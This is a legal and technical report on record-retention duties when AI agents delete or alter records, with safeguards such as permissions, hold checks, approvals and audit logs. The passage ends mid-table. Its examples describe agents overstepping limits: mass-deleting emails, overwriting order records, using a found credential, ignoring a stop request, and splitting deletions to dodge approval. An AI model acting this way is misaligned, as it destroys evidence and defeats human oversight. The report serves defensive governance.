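The SEC would probably treat the noncompliant storage as more serious than the deletion. The deletion was a single accident, with no sign that anyone intended it. Running a brokerage for years without compliant storage looks much more like reckless disregard of a regulatory requirement, which would allow a middle-tier penalty. Noticing the deletion on day 6 would have saved the records, but the storage would still have broken the rule.

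Suppose the brokerage also had a write-once archive. The archive copied every email when it was sent or received and every order record when it was completed, and the agent's credential did not let it change the contents or shorten the retention periods. If the agent does the same damage to the mail and order systems, the firm has probably not broken Rule 17a-4. The rule requires a complete copy in a compliant system that the firm can promptly produce, and the archive meets that requirement. The firm does not also have to keep email in an employee's mailbox. It can still give the customer all 6,000 emails and the original time stamps, so nothing is lost for the purposes of Rule 37(e).

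An audit-trail system would also preserve the emails. The agent could remove all 40,000 from view, but the system would record when each was deleted and could re-create it. This works only if the agent's credential does not also allow it to erase the trail.

The result depends on what the archive captured and when. If it covered email but not the order database, the firm would still be in breach over the 3,000 order records. If it copied mailboxes only once a night, it would have missed any email the agent deleted on the day it arrived.

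## Retention duties in other fields, and duties to delete

Nearly all companies, not only brokerages, must keep some records by law. The rules differ in what an organisation must keep, how long it must keep it, whether it can break them without being at fault, and whether it must protect the records against alteration. Data protection law adds the opposite duty, to delete personal data that is no longer needed.

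| Who must keep what | Minimum period | Does a breach require fault? | Protection against alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures and swaps firms: records required by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), under its Rule 1.31 | 5 years; for a swap, its life plus 5 years; for records of oral communications, 1 year | No | "Appropriate systems and controls" that ensure authenticity and reliability |
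| Public companies: books, records and accounts, under section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act | None stated | Not for civil liability; a crime requires knowledge | Internal accounting controls; a separate SEC rule bans falsification |
| Healthcare providers and insurers: electronic patient data, under the Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) | None for patient records; 6 years for security policies and similar documents | No, but the breach lies in poor safeguards, not in the loss itself | Policies against improper alteration or destruction; systems that record and examine activity |
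| Drug makers and others regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA): electronic records, under Part 11 | Set by other FDA rules; for drug batch records, usually 1 year after the batch expires | No | Time-stamped audit trail; changes must not obscure earlier entries |
| Private employers: personnel and hiring records, under 29 CFR 1602.14 | 1 year; after a discrimination charge, until the case ends | No | None stated |
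| Taxpayers: records that support a tax return, under section 6001 of the Internal Revenue Code | As long as they may matter to a tax question; 4 years for payroll taxes | No, but a crime requires wilfulness | Tax authority guidance calls for reasonable controls against unauthorised changes and deletions |
| Federal agencies: official records, under the Federal Records Act | Set by schedules that the National Archives approves; some are permanent | No; the regulations expressly cover accidental destruction | Controls such as audit trails |

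### Rules that require a result and rules that require safeguards

Trade associations recommended CFTC Rule 1.31 to the SEC as a looser model. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. The CFTC then moved to what the Federal Register (2017) describes as a less prescriptive, principles-based approach. Firms can now choose their own method, but under the current text, in eCFR's *Regulatory records; retention and production*, a firm still "shall keep" each record for the full period. A futures broker could argue that telling its AI agent not to delete anything was an appropriate control, but the broker would still be in breach if the agent deleted the records anyway.

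The CFTC's definition of a record includes stored data about how and when the record was created, formatted or modified. An agent that compresses order records and discards their modification history therefore destroys required records, even if it keeps every price and quantity.

HIPAA's Security Rule requires a hospital to have safeguards such as policies, backups and activity logs, but a lost file is not automatically a violation. In 2021 the Fifth Circuit threw out a $4.3 million penalty against the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which had lost unencrypted devices holding patient data. One of the court's reasons was that the rule required a mechanism for encryption but did not require it to work every time.

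Section 13(b)(2) requires a public company's books to reflect its transactions accurately and fairly, in reasonable detail, but does not say how long the company must keep them. The section can apply where the criminal statutes do not. If an AI agent invents ledger entries to make two accounts match and nobody notices, no person has committed a crime, but the books are wrong, and the SEC can bring a civil case without proving that anyone intended this. The statute defines reasonable detail as what would satisfy prudent officials in their own affairs, so a few trivial entries might not violate the section.

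The FDA's Part 11 requires an audit trail of "operator entries and actions". The SEC dropped similar wording from its draft of Rule 17a-4. A drug maker could argue that an AI agent is not an operator, but Part 11 also forbids changes that obscure earlier information, regardless of who makes them. Since 2003 the FDA has said it will use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, but not the underlying duties to keep records.

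Tax law enforces record-keeping mainly by placing the burden of proof on the taxpayer, so a company that cannot support a deduction usually loses it. For some business expenses, taxpayers may reconstruct records lost through circumstances beyond their control, such as a fire or flood. A deletion by a company's own AI agent would be hard to fit into that exception.

Federal agencies must report accidental destruction of records to the National Archives. Its regulations also treat deleting a record that is under a litigation hold as unauthorised, even if the normal retention period has ended.

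### Using a retention breach in a lawsuit

A claimant can sometimes get an adverse inference because the other side broke a record-retention rule. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001). Byrnie, who was 64, had taught high-school art for more than 21 years and had been a substitute teacher at Cromwell High School in Connecticut for five. He applied for a part-time job at the school, which instead hired a 42-year-old woman who had never taught art at that level. The school said he had interviewed badly. Its lawyers had based that explanation on a memorandum by the principal, and the notes behind the memorandum later disappeared.

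Federal regulations required the school district to keep its hiring records for two years, but its policy was to destroy them soon after filling a post. According to *Destruction of records that may be relevant in pending litigation* (2011), a summary on the public employment law blog NYPPL, Judge Rosemary Pooler held that an employer who breaks such a rule may breach the duty required for an adverse inference, at least in a discrimination case. The district did not claim that it had destroyed the records by accident, and the court treated destruction under the policy as intentional. The destruction and other weaknesses in the school's explanation were together enough to revive Byrnie's claims that the school had rejected him because of his age and sex.

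To get an adverse inference from the loss of records that a regulation required someone to keep, a claimant must belong to the group that the regulation protects, and the records must be relevant. Rogers (2013), in *Camille Grosdidier v. Broadcasting Board of Governors, Chairman*, applied those conditions to a broadcaster at Voice of America who had been denied a promotion. Two of her three interviewers had destroyed their notes, which a regulation required them to keep for a year. Rogers held that Grosdidier was entitled to the inference without proving bad faith. Grosdidier still lost, because the third interviewer's notes and the panel's written reasons survived, and the missing notes could not reasonably have outweighed them. Rogers cited decisions from the Second and Fourth Circuits that also did not require bad faith, and decisions from the Fifth, Seventh and Tenth that did.

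Courts have drawn similar inferences outside employment law. Inside Government Contracts (2017) describes a whistleblower's case against Capitol Supply, which sold goods to the federal government and failed to keep documents showing where the goods were made. The court allowed an inference that the company had broken the trade rules on country of origin.

A company's own retention policy carries less weight than a regulation. In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Performance Food Group, Inc* (2019), a case in the federal district court in Maryland, the commission (EEOC) alleged that a food distributor had lost 23,769 paper job applications. The judge counted only the applications that the company was still legally required to keep when it received notice of the claims, which left between 3,784 and 8,542 across its facilities. The company's policy recommended keeping rejected applications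 for two years, while the law required only one, but the judge held that the policy did not have the force of law.

The company could not produce any hold notice, and the judge found it at least negligent. But he refused an adverse inference because the Fourth Circuit requires wilful destruction, by which he meant deliberate destruction, a lower standard than bad faith. An employer that loses applications by accident does not meet that standard, but one that shreds them on purpose under a policy, as Cromwell did, might.

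### Why a retention breach does not satisfy Rule 37(e)

*Byrnie* is much less useful for electronic records in federal court. According to the committee note reprinted by the e-Discovery Team, breaking a retention rule does not in itself breach the duty to preserve, because such rules may serve purposes unrelated to the lawsuit. Breaking a retention rule also does not prove intent to deprive.

Suppose an employer's AI agent screens job applications and deletes the files of rejected candidates after 90 days. The employer has broken the one-year rule. Rule 37(e) does not apply to a file if nobody could foresee a claim when the agent deleted it. If a candidate had already filed a discrimination charge, both the regulation and the duty to preserve required the employer to keep the file. Even then, the candidate could get an adverse inference only by proving intent to deprive. If the employer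 had kept the file on paper and destroyed it on the same schedule, a court in the Second Circuit could follow *Byrnie*.

In *E.E.O.C. v. GMRI, Inc*, Goodman (2017) had to apply the Eleventh Circuit's common law to lost paper records and Rule 37(e) to lost emails. The EEOC accused the restaurant chain Seasons 52 of rejecting older applicants, and said it had lost paper applications, interview booklets and managers' emails. The chain had issued its first holds to only two people, in December 2010, and sent none to other restaurants until at least May 2015. Goodman refused to order an inference against the chain about either the paper or the emails at that stage, but he let the EEOC present evidence of the losses to the jury. The jury could draw an inference about the emails if it first found that the chain intended to deprive the EEOC of them.

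The regulation can still help a claimant under Rule 37(e). An employer that was legally required to keep a file can hardly argue that preserving it was too expensive, and setting an agent to delete files after 90 days is evidence that someone failed to check the regulation.

### Deletion and alteration as data breaches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board gives accidental deletion as an example. An AI agent can therefore cause a data breach by deleting or altering personal data, even if no outsider sees it.

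The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It need not notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. It must document every breach, including those it need not report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring notice to the regulator only for high-risk breaches.

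The risk depends on what people needed the data for. Few people would suffer if an agent deleted a newsletter list, but an overwritten record of a drug allergy could kill someone. Temporary loss counts too. If PocketOS's customers had been European rental firms, they would have been the controllers and PocketOS a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. PocketOS would have had to tell them of the breach without undue delay. Each firm would then have decided whether a weekend without booking records put its customers at enough risk to report.

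Under the guidance, a controller becomes aware of a breach when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. An unread entry in an agent's log probably does not start the 72 hours. But the GDPR also requires appropriate security, so a controller that takes weeks to notice a mass deletion may also have violated that requirement.

The GDPR also forbids keeping identifiable personal data for longer than necessary. A Berlin regulator fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million over an archive that held old tenants' data and had no means of deleting it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case that regulators can impose such fines only for intentional or negligent violations, but that management need not have known about them. Anyone who puts all their records in write-once storage to protect them from an agent could face a similar problem, because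 that storage can also prevent deletions the law requires.

### An erasure request for a file under a legal hold

Suppose a furniture retailer that sells in Ireland and the United States uses an AI agent to handle erasure requests. An Irish customer asks the agent to delete everything about her. The agent confirms her identity, sees that she last ordered four years ago, and deletes her file. The file contained an invoice for a bunk bed, two emails complaining that a rail had come loose, and her marketing preferences. Three weeks earlier, the retailer's lawyers had put all complaints about that bed under a legal hold because an injured American customer was suing in federal court.

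Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can demand that an organisation erase their data if it no longer needs the data for the original purpose. One exception covers data that the organisation needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. This exception would probably cover the two emails, even though the woman who wrote them is not a party to the lawsuit, because it is not expressly limited to any particular party's claims or to European courts.

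The other exception covers data that EU law or a member state's law requires the organisation to keep. It would protect the invoice, because Irish tax law requires businesses to keep such records for six years. An American retention rule or court order would not qualify, so the retailer has to rely on the exception for legal claims to keep the emails.

Neither exception covers the marketing preferences. The agent should have deleted those, kept the invoice and the emails, and told the customer within a month why it kept those records. The retailer could have extended the deadline by two months for a complex request, so the agent did not need to finish in seconds.

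To get this right, the agent would have needed to know:

- whether any hold covered the file, including one that described a product or a period and did not name the customer;
- which documents in the file the hold covered, and whether it was still in force;
- which European retention laws applied to the rest, and when their periods ended;
- whether anyone reasonably anticipated a claim for which the lawyers had not yet issued a hold.

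The first is easy to miss, because a search for the customer's name would have found nothing if the hold notice referred to complaints about a bunk bed. The agent could not look up the last item, since it depends on a lawyer's judgement about a dispute that may not yet appear in any system.

In the American lawsuit, the retailer might argue that European law forced it to delete the emails. An Ohio federal court rejected a similar argument in *Drips Holdings v. Teledrip* in 2022. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, after the defendant was on notice of likely trademark litigation, it cut the retention period for its Slack messages from indefinite to seven days, citing a California privacy law and an ISO standard. The court found that neither required the deletion, and ordered the jury to presume that the messages were unfavourable to the defendant. The retailer's argument would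 also fail, because the GDPR did not require it to delete the emails. But its agent was answering a genuine request, and nobody changed a retention policy as a lawsuit approached, so the court would probably order curative measures at most.

If the retailer told the agent to refuse every deletion request while any lawsuit was under way, it would break the GDPR by keeping data that no exception covers. Troutman Pepper Locke also names 16 US states whose privacy laws limit the personal data a company may keep, and advises companies to write narrow holds and release them when the case ends. A narrow hold is harder for an agent to apply than a broad one, because the agent has to decide which documents in a file the hold covers.

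### If the brokerage were a hospital

Suppose an American hospital gives the same agent the same credential and the same instruction to cut storage costs. The agent deletes 40,000 emails and overwrites 3,000 medication orders with copies without the times. A patient is suing for malpractice, and 6,000 of the deleted emails belong to two doctors under a legal hold.

The hospital may not have broken any retention rule by losing most of the emails. Hospitals have no general federal rule like Rule 17a-4, which requires brokerages to keep all their business email. The loss matters mainly for emails that belong in a patient's medical record or that the hospital has to preserve for the lawsuit.

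The medication orders are more serious. Hospitals that take Medicare patients must keep medical records for at least five years, and each entry must be complete, dated and timed. Many states require hospitals to keep records longer. The hospital is therefore in breach over the orders, much as the brokerage was. Patients may also be harmed, since a doctor who cannot see when a patient last had a drug may give it again too soon.

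Under HIPAA, the hospital could cite the M.D. Anderson decision and argue that the law required safeguards, not perfect results. It would have to show that it had assessed the risk of giving an agent an administrator credential, regularly reviewed system activity, and kept retrievable exact copies of patient data. That would be hard to show, because its snapshots lasted seven days and nobody noticed the deletion until day 12. If the violation did not involve wilful neglect, the hospital can avoid a penalty by correcting it within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. It could improve its safeguards in that time, even if it could not recover the missing times.

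The agent's supplier is also more exposed under HIPAA. A company that handles patient data on a hospital's behalf is a "business associate", so the regulator can penalise it directly for its own poor safeguards. A liability cap in its contract with the hospital would not limit that penalty.

The hospital would probably not have to send patients a HIPAA breach notice, because the law defines a breach as improper acquisition, access, use or disclosure, and deletion alone is none of these. A hospital in Dublin would normally have 72 hours from day 12 to notify the Irish regulator. It might also have to tell the patients, because missing medication times could put them at high risk.

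In federal court, the patient would face the same Rule 37(e) requirements as the brokerage's customer. But most malpractice cases go to state courts, and some of those are more favorable to patients. In 1987, Florida's Supreme Court ruled in a case where a hospital could not produce the surgeon's report of an operation. It held that if a hospital negligently fails to keep a record the law requires, and its absence hinders the patient's case, the hospital has to prove that the treatment was not negligent. If a patient says a drug was given too late, the missing record of when it was given could have this effect.

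## What an AI agent should be permitted to do to records

The brokerage's AI agent deleted 40,000 emails because the mail system allowed it to. The firm could have told the agent to leave certain mailboxes alone, or given it a credential that the mail system would reject for any deletion. Such a credential works even if the agent disobeys instructions, so using one is much stronger evidence of care than giving an instruction.

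### Instructions and permissions

An instruction is text that the model processes along with the rest of its task. The model may misread it, wrongly conclude that it doesn't apply, or lose track of it during a long job. A permission operates outside the model. When the agent sends a delete command, the mail server checks whether the agent's credential allows it and rejects the command if it doesn't.

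The US standards institute, NIST, and two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA, treat limits on an agent's access and clear instructions about its task as separate controls. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists them under different items. The agencies also advise organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

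A written prohibition is therefore weak evidence of reasonable steps if the credential still allowed the deletion, because nothing would have stopped an agent that ignored it. Restricting a credential is often quick, so the effort involved is a poor excuse for relying on a written instruction alone. It is also easier to prove that a restriction works, because an administrator can log in with the agent's credential, try to delete a test email and keep the error message as an exhibit. Testing a prompt proves less, because a model that obeys an instruction in a short test may disregard it in a longer task.

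Deployers have little data on how often agents destroy records by mistake. Press reports cover the accidents but not the tasks that went well. Rivasseau's experiment measured how often models deleted evidence when a chief executive asked them to, not how often they deleted records by mistake. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that agents with broad access may delete entire datasets, but gives no rate.

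An error rate per action could also mislead, because one misjudgement can affect many records. The brokerage's agent misjudged its task once and applied that judgement to 40,000 emails. Until better figures exist, a deployer should set permissions according to the worst thing an agent could do with a credential, even if the agent usually behaves well.

### Keeping the originals out of reach

An agent should have read-only access by default. It can then search mailboxes, measure what takes up space and propose deletions, but a person or a separate program has to carry them out. If this works, the agent destroys nothing and a court has no loss to consider.

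Read-only access often fails because the agent obtains a second credential. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, and NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find "orphaned credentials" and use them to gain more access. An agent that runs under an employee's account doesn't need a second credential, because it can already do whatever the employee can. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

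The credential for the live system should not work on the backups or the archive. Static API keys make this difficult because they often give broad access to a service, and anyone who holds one can use it. Newer tokens can be short-lived and limited to one system and a few operations. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), an industry proposal, would give each agent a short-lived identity and check it again before every critical operation. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

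Separate credentials protect little if they are all stored in one folder, or if the live credential belongs to an administrator who can create the others. When the separation holds, evidence that survives in a backup can be restored, so the fourth condition of Rule 37(e), that the lost information cannot be restored or replaced, is not met.

A write-once copy protects against both alteration and deletion, and it can satisfy Rule 17a-4. But some storage products have a weaker mode that lets an administrator remove the write protection early, so an agent with an administrator credential could remove it too. The system also has to make the copy before the agent can change the record.

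### Making deletion reversible and slow

Many systems can delete a record in two stages. They first hide it, then erase it after a set period, such as 30 days. Until then, anyone with the right permission can restore it, so it is not lost under Rule 37(e).

In two-stage deletion, the period between hiding a record and erasing it has to be longer than the deployer is likely to take to notice a mistake. The agent must also be unable to erase hidden records itself. Hidden records still take up space, so an agent told to cut storage costs may see that its deletions saved nothing and empty the recycle bin. Two-stage deletion doesn't protect a record that an agent overwrites, unless the system keeps earlier versions.

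Limiting how fast an agent can delete records reduces the damage done before anyone notices. If the brokerage's mail system had let the agent delete only 200 emails a day, the agent would have deleted 2,400 by day 12. The seven-day snapshots would still have held the most recent 1,400, so the firm would have permanently lost about 1,000. The limit has to be on records rather than commands, because a single command erased everything at PocketOS. It also has to apply to all of a deployer's agents combined, or each could delete up to the limit.

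In a lawsuit, a limit on how fast an agent can delete or alter records is evidence that the organization took reasonable steps to preserve them, and it reduces the prejudice to the other side. The limit is less useful under Rule 17a-4, because losing even one required record is a breach.

Someone also needs the authority and the technical means to shut the agent down. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" an agent's activity. In practice this means revoking its credentials and cancelling its scheduled jobs. Sending it a message is not enough. In *Capconvert*, Benjamin Brown's agent kept using data after he told it to stop. The deployer should name the people who can shut the agent down, including someone available at night. The lawyers who issue legal holds should know whom to call.

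Shutting down an agent is too slow to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds. Shutdown matters most when an agent deletes a little every day, or when a new lawsuit makes an old deletion schedule unlawful.

### Checking for legal holds

A deployer can enforce a legal hold by sending every deletion through a separate program that checks a list of current holds. The program compares the record's owner, date and subject with those holds and blocks the deletion if they match. It should also block deletions when the list is unavailable. Many business email systems have a simpler built-in version that keeps a copy of anything a user deletes from a held mailbox. Either method fails if the agent's credential lets it edit the list or release the hold.

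This control bears most directly on whether a party took reasonable steps, because it makes software enforce the lawyers' notice. It would also help an English litigant show that it had suspended the relevant deletion processes, as Practice Direction 57AD requires.

The check can miss records that should be kept, because lawyers may take weeks to add a new dispute to the list, and some holds, like the furniture retailer's, describe a product without naming a customer. The list will also miss records that nobody thought to include, such as the order records in the customer's lawsuit. An AI model could suggest records that a hold might cover, but it should not be allowed to decide that a record can be deleted.

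When the program refuses a request, it should alert the lawyers as well as the administrator. A refused deletion may be what NIST, NSA and CISA call a near-miss, an event that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. After the first alert, the company knows that this agent tries to delete evidence. If it then gives the agent wider access and loses other records, it will struggle to argue that the loss was unforeseeable.

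### Human approval

A deployer can require a person to approve any deletion of more than a set number of records, such as 100. The agent submits a list and waits for approval, and the system deletes only the records on the approved list, so the agent cannot get approval for one set and delete another. The system should also add small requests together, because an agent could avoid the threshold by splitting a large deletion into batches.

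The main weakness of requiring human approval is what NIST calls "consent fatigue", in which frequent requests teach people to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. NIST compares this to an attack on login systems in which criminals send approval requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one. The comparison is plausible, but NIST offers no measurements of how people respond to requests from AI agents. A deployer can measure this itself by occasionally inserting a request that the approver should refuse, much as companies send staff fake phishing emails.

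NIST mentions one remedy that AI suppliers are developing, a "flight plan" that a person approves once for a whole series of actions. The plan reduces interruptions, but a mistake in it affects every action it covers. Blocking most deletions outright is more reliable, because it leaves few enough requests for someone to read.

Approvers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. The PocketOS agent assumed its deletion would affect only the test environment, so an approval request it wrote might have repeated that assumption. The system itself should show how many records the request covers, whose they are, when their retention periods end and whether anyone could restore them.

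An approval also creates a witness, because the customer's lawyers could ask the person who approved deleting 40,000 emails what they thought the emails were. If that person had approved 300 requests that morning, the approval process would look like a formality, and the brokerage would have trouble presenting it as a reasonable step.

### FINRA's oversight reports

FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports each year on what it has observed at its member firms. The 2026 report, published on 9 December 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

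In that edition FINRA (2025) warned that agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority", and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to require human oversight, and how to track and restrict what the agent does. In a separate section on technology, it listed effective practices it had seen at firms, including giving human and non-human accounts only the access they need, storing encrypted backups off the network, and regularly testing whether the backups can be restored. As far as the facts show, the brokerage in the running example had done none of this for its agent.

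FINRA was still gathering information in January, when it published a post that outlined early uses of AI agents and asked firms how they were approaching them (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026).

The 2027 edition, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that the suggested practices include narrow system access, detailed activity logs and clear shutdown authority. FINRA also suggested keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. That might have protected the brokerage's order records, if its order database counts as a trading system. But the suggestion doesn't cover mail archives, so a firm that followed only this suggestion could still let an agent empty mailboxes.

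A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. That figure covers every kind of generative AI, so it doesn't show how many brokerages let an agent change or delete records. In the 2026 edition, the most common use was summarising documents and extracting information from them.

The 2026 edition states that it creates no new legal requirements. But FINRA's Rule 3110 already requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system, and DLA Piper (2025) interprets the report to mean that FINRA expects firms using generative AI to show they have one through some human oversight or adapted quality testing. Limits on an agent's permissions can therefore prevent a brokerage from breaching Rule 17a-4, which applies regardless of fault, and if records are lost anyway, they help the firm answer a separate charge of poor supervision.

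### NIST's unfinished guidance

Federal guidance for other industries is less developed. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST paper from February, asked the public how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how to connect an agent's action to the person who authorised it. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference listing from November, counts more than 600 formal responses and mentions a planned demonstration project. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the responsible NIST centre (NCCoE), still invites comments.

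NIST has also published a blog post on design principles, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned sets of more detailed security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, though NIST appears to have published neither. "Super intelligence" in that title just means AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use the new term.

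The joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is further along, but it is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents, adding only that the practices "may also apply to deployers". A claimant could still cite it to show that the risk was well known and that precautions existed, and a deployer that followed it could cite it as evidence that it took reasonable steps.

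### Permissions for the brokerage

The following permissions would let the brokerage's agent save some storage without destroying anything the firm must keep. The 30-day period and the approval thresholds are examples.

| Record class | Retention rule | What the agent may do | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email in the two mailboxes under the legal hold | Keep until the lawyers release the hold, and for at least 3 years if it is business email | Read | Nobody can approve deletion while the hold lasts |
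| Other email less than 3 years old | 3 years for business email; treat all of it as business email | Read; propose moving it to cheaper storage | Compliance officer, for each move |
| Email more than 3 years old, under no hold | Period over, unless another rule applies | Hide it for 30 days; a separate program then erases it | Records manager, above 100 emails |
| Order records | 3 years, including the time stamps | Read; make compressed copies but leave the originals | Compliance officer, before anyone relies on the copies |
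| Duplicate software installers and temporary files | None, unless a hold covers them | Hide them for 30 days; a separate program then erases them | IT manager, above 1,000 files |
| Backups and the write-once archive | Same as the records they contain | Nothing | Not applicable |

These permissions would have prevented the loss. The mail system would have rejected the agent's first delete command because all 40,000 emails were less than three years old, and the order system would have blocked the agent from overwriting the originals. The firm's storage might still have violated Rule 17a-4, but the agent would not have made the problem worse.

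The other controls matter if someone sets a permission wrongly or the agent finds another credential. Some would have saved far more than others on their own.

| Only control in place | Emails saved, out of 40,000 | Order records saved, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | All | All |
| Separate credentials for live systems and backups | None, because the snapshots expired on schedule | None, for the same reason |
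| Deletion that hides records for 30 days | All, restored on day 12 | None, unless the system also kept earlier versions |
| Check against the list of legal holds | 6,000 | None, because the hold did not mention order records |
| Human approval | All, if the approver read the request and refused | All, if overwriting also needed approval |
| Write-once copies | All, if the archive covered email | All, if it covered order records |
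| Limit of 200 records a day in each system | About 39,000 | About 2,000, if the limit also covered changes |
| Shutdown authority | None, because nobody noticed until day 12 | None, for the same reason |

The hold check would have saved all the emails that matter most in the customer's lawsuit, but the firm would still have had to explain the loss of the other 34,000 to the SEC. Two-stage deletion would have saved every email but no order records, so a firm that tested it only on email would not have noticed that the time stamps were lost.

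### What the controls cost

The controls make the agent less useful. Under the permissions above, it could not delete recent email, and someone would have to approve its larger proposals. Reviewing 40,000 emails at 30 seconds each would take one person about 333 hours, or eight working weeks. In practice, people would approve whole classes of records, such as all email older than three years from former employees, and accept that some mistakes will get through.

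Storage costs also rise. A write-once archive adds a full copy of everything it covers, and hidden records take up space for another month. Keeping the original order records alongside compressed copies takes more space than keeping only the originals, so compression saves nothing until the originals' retention period ends. The brokerage might reasonably conclude that it should not have given the order records to the agent.

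Some of these controls may be unavailable to a small company even if it is willing to pay for them. PocketOS could not restrict its Railway token, so it could only have protected its database by keeping the token where no agent could find it or by storing a copy of the database with another company. A judge would probably expect less of PocketOS than of a brokerage, but an independent backup costs little compared with losing a production database.

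The controls also leave more data to search in litigation. The company still has the hidden emails and archived copies, so an opponent can request them, and the company would have trouble arguing that a recycle bin is too difficult to search. Its lawyers then have to review old messages that an ordinary deletion schedule would have removed.

A regulator may not accept that hiding a record is the same as erasing it, so a company that hides records for a long period before erasing them could miss the GDPR's one-month limit for erasure requests. The program that erases records therefore needs a faster route for valid requests. It should erase all other records on schedule, once their retention period has ended and no hold applies. Otherwise, the company risks a fine like Deutsche Wohnen's.

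## Audit logs as a safeguard and as evidence

Permissions limit what an AI agent can do to records, but someone still has to check what it did within those limits. A log of the agent's actions can reveal a mistake while the records are still recoverable. In a dispute, the log may be the only reliable account of a deletion, because nobody was watching when the agent acted.

### What a log entry should contain

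Engineers usually design logs to help find faults, so a typical entry gives a command, a time and perhaps an error code. Lawyers need more than that. The table shows what a good log would have recorded for one of the brokerage's 40,000 deleted emails. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry for one email | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Person who assigned the task | IT administrator, employee 0412 | Whose purpose matters when a court looks for intent |
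| Instruction | "Cut storage costs", with the full text and any standing instructions | Whether the deletion was within the task, and what precautions the firm took |
| Model and agent version | Model name, release number and settings | Whether the supplier's product had changed, and how to repeat the run |
| Credential | Mail administrator credential, used by storage-agent-1 | Who gave the agent the power to delete, and whether an employee or the agent acted |
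| Action, target and time | Permanently deleted message 18204 from employee A's mailbox at 02:14:09 | What the firm lost, and whether it already had a duty to preserve it |
| State before | 46 KB, sent 11 months earlier, with sender, recipients and a digital fingerprint | Who may have another copy, and whether that copy is identical |
| State after | Absent from the mail system; still in a snapshot that expires in 7 days | Whether anyone can restore it, and by when |
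| Approval | None | Who knew about the deletion in advance |
| Legal hold check | None | Whether the firm took reasonable steps |

A credential only partly shows who authorised a task, but it can seem sufficient, so engineers may leave the person who assigned the task out of the log. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted. The mail server accepted the administrator credential, but that doesn't prove that anyone responsible for the records had agreed to the task.

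When a task passes through several agents, the instructions can change in a handoff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) recommends an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff. If the brokerage's agent had passed its job to a second agent as "delete old email", anyone reading only the second agent's log would have reason to think that somebody at the firm had ordered a purge.

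When an agent alters a record, the most important thing to log is what the record contained before the change. For each order record, a good entry would show the original time stamp (for example, 09:31:07) and the empty field that replaced it. A log that stored the old value of every changed field would have preserved all 3,000 sets of time stamps. Deciding what to log is harder for deleted emails, because storing their full text would turn the log into a second mail archive. A fingerprint of each email takes almost no space and can confirm that a recipient's copy is genuine, but nobody can rebuild the email from it.

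### An alert within seven days

The brokerage kept its snapshots for 7 days and noticed the loss on day 12, when the snapshots it needed were gone. Even a perfect log would not have helped the brokerage restore the data if nobody had read the log until day 12.

Suppose instead that the logging system sends an alert whenever an agent deletes or changes more than 100 records in a day. The brokerage's agent would pass that limit early in its run. If the records manager opened the alert the next morning, about six days would remain before the snapshots expired. The manager would revoke the agent's credential, stop the snapshots from expiring, and restore the 40,000 emails and the 3,000 order records. The firm might still lose a few emails that arrived between the last snapshot and the deletion, but nothing else would be lost for the purposes of Rule 37(e).

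The alert has to count changes as well as deletions, or it would catch the missing emails but overlook the altered order records. It should not go only to a mailbox that the agent manages, because the agent might delete it. If nobody responds within a day, the system should contact someone else. If the threshold is too low, people would get so many alerts that they would stop reading them.

### How a hash chain reveals tampering

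The brokerage's opponent may suspect that someone edited the log after the loss. A cryptographic hash, which is a short value that a program calculates from a piece of data, can help to answer that suspicion. The same data always gives the same hash, but even a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the previous entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, calculates each hash by applying the standard function SHA-256 to the previous entry's hash and the current entry's sequence number and contents. The four-character hashes below are made up, since real SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters when written out.

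| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14:08, opened employee A's mailbox | 0000 | 3f8a |
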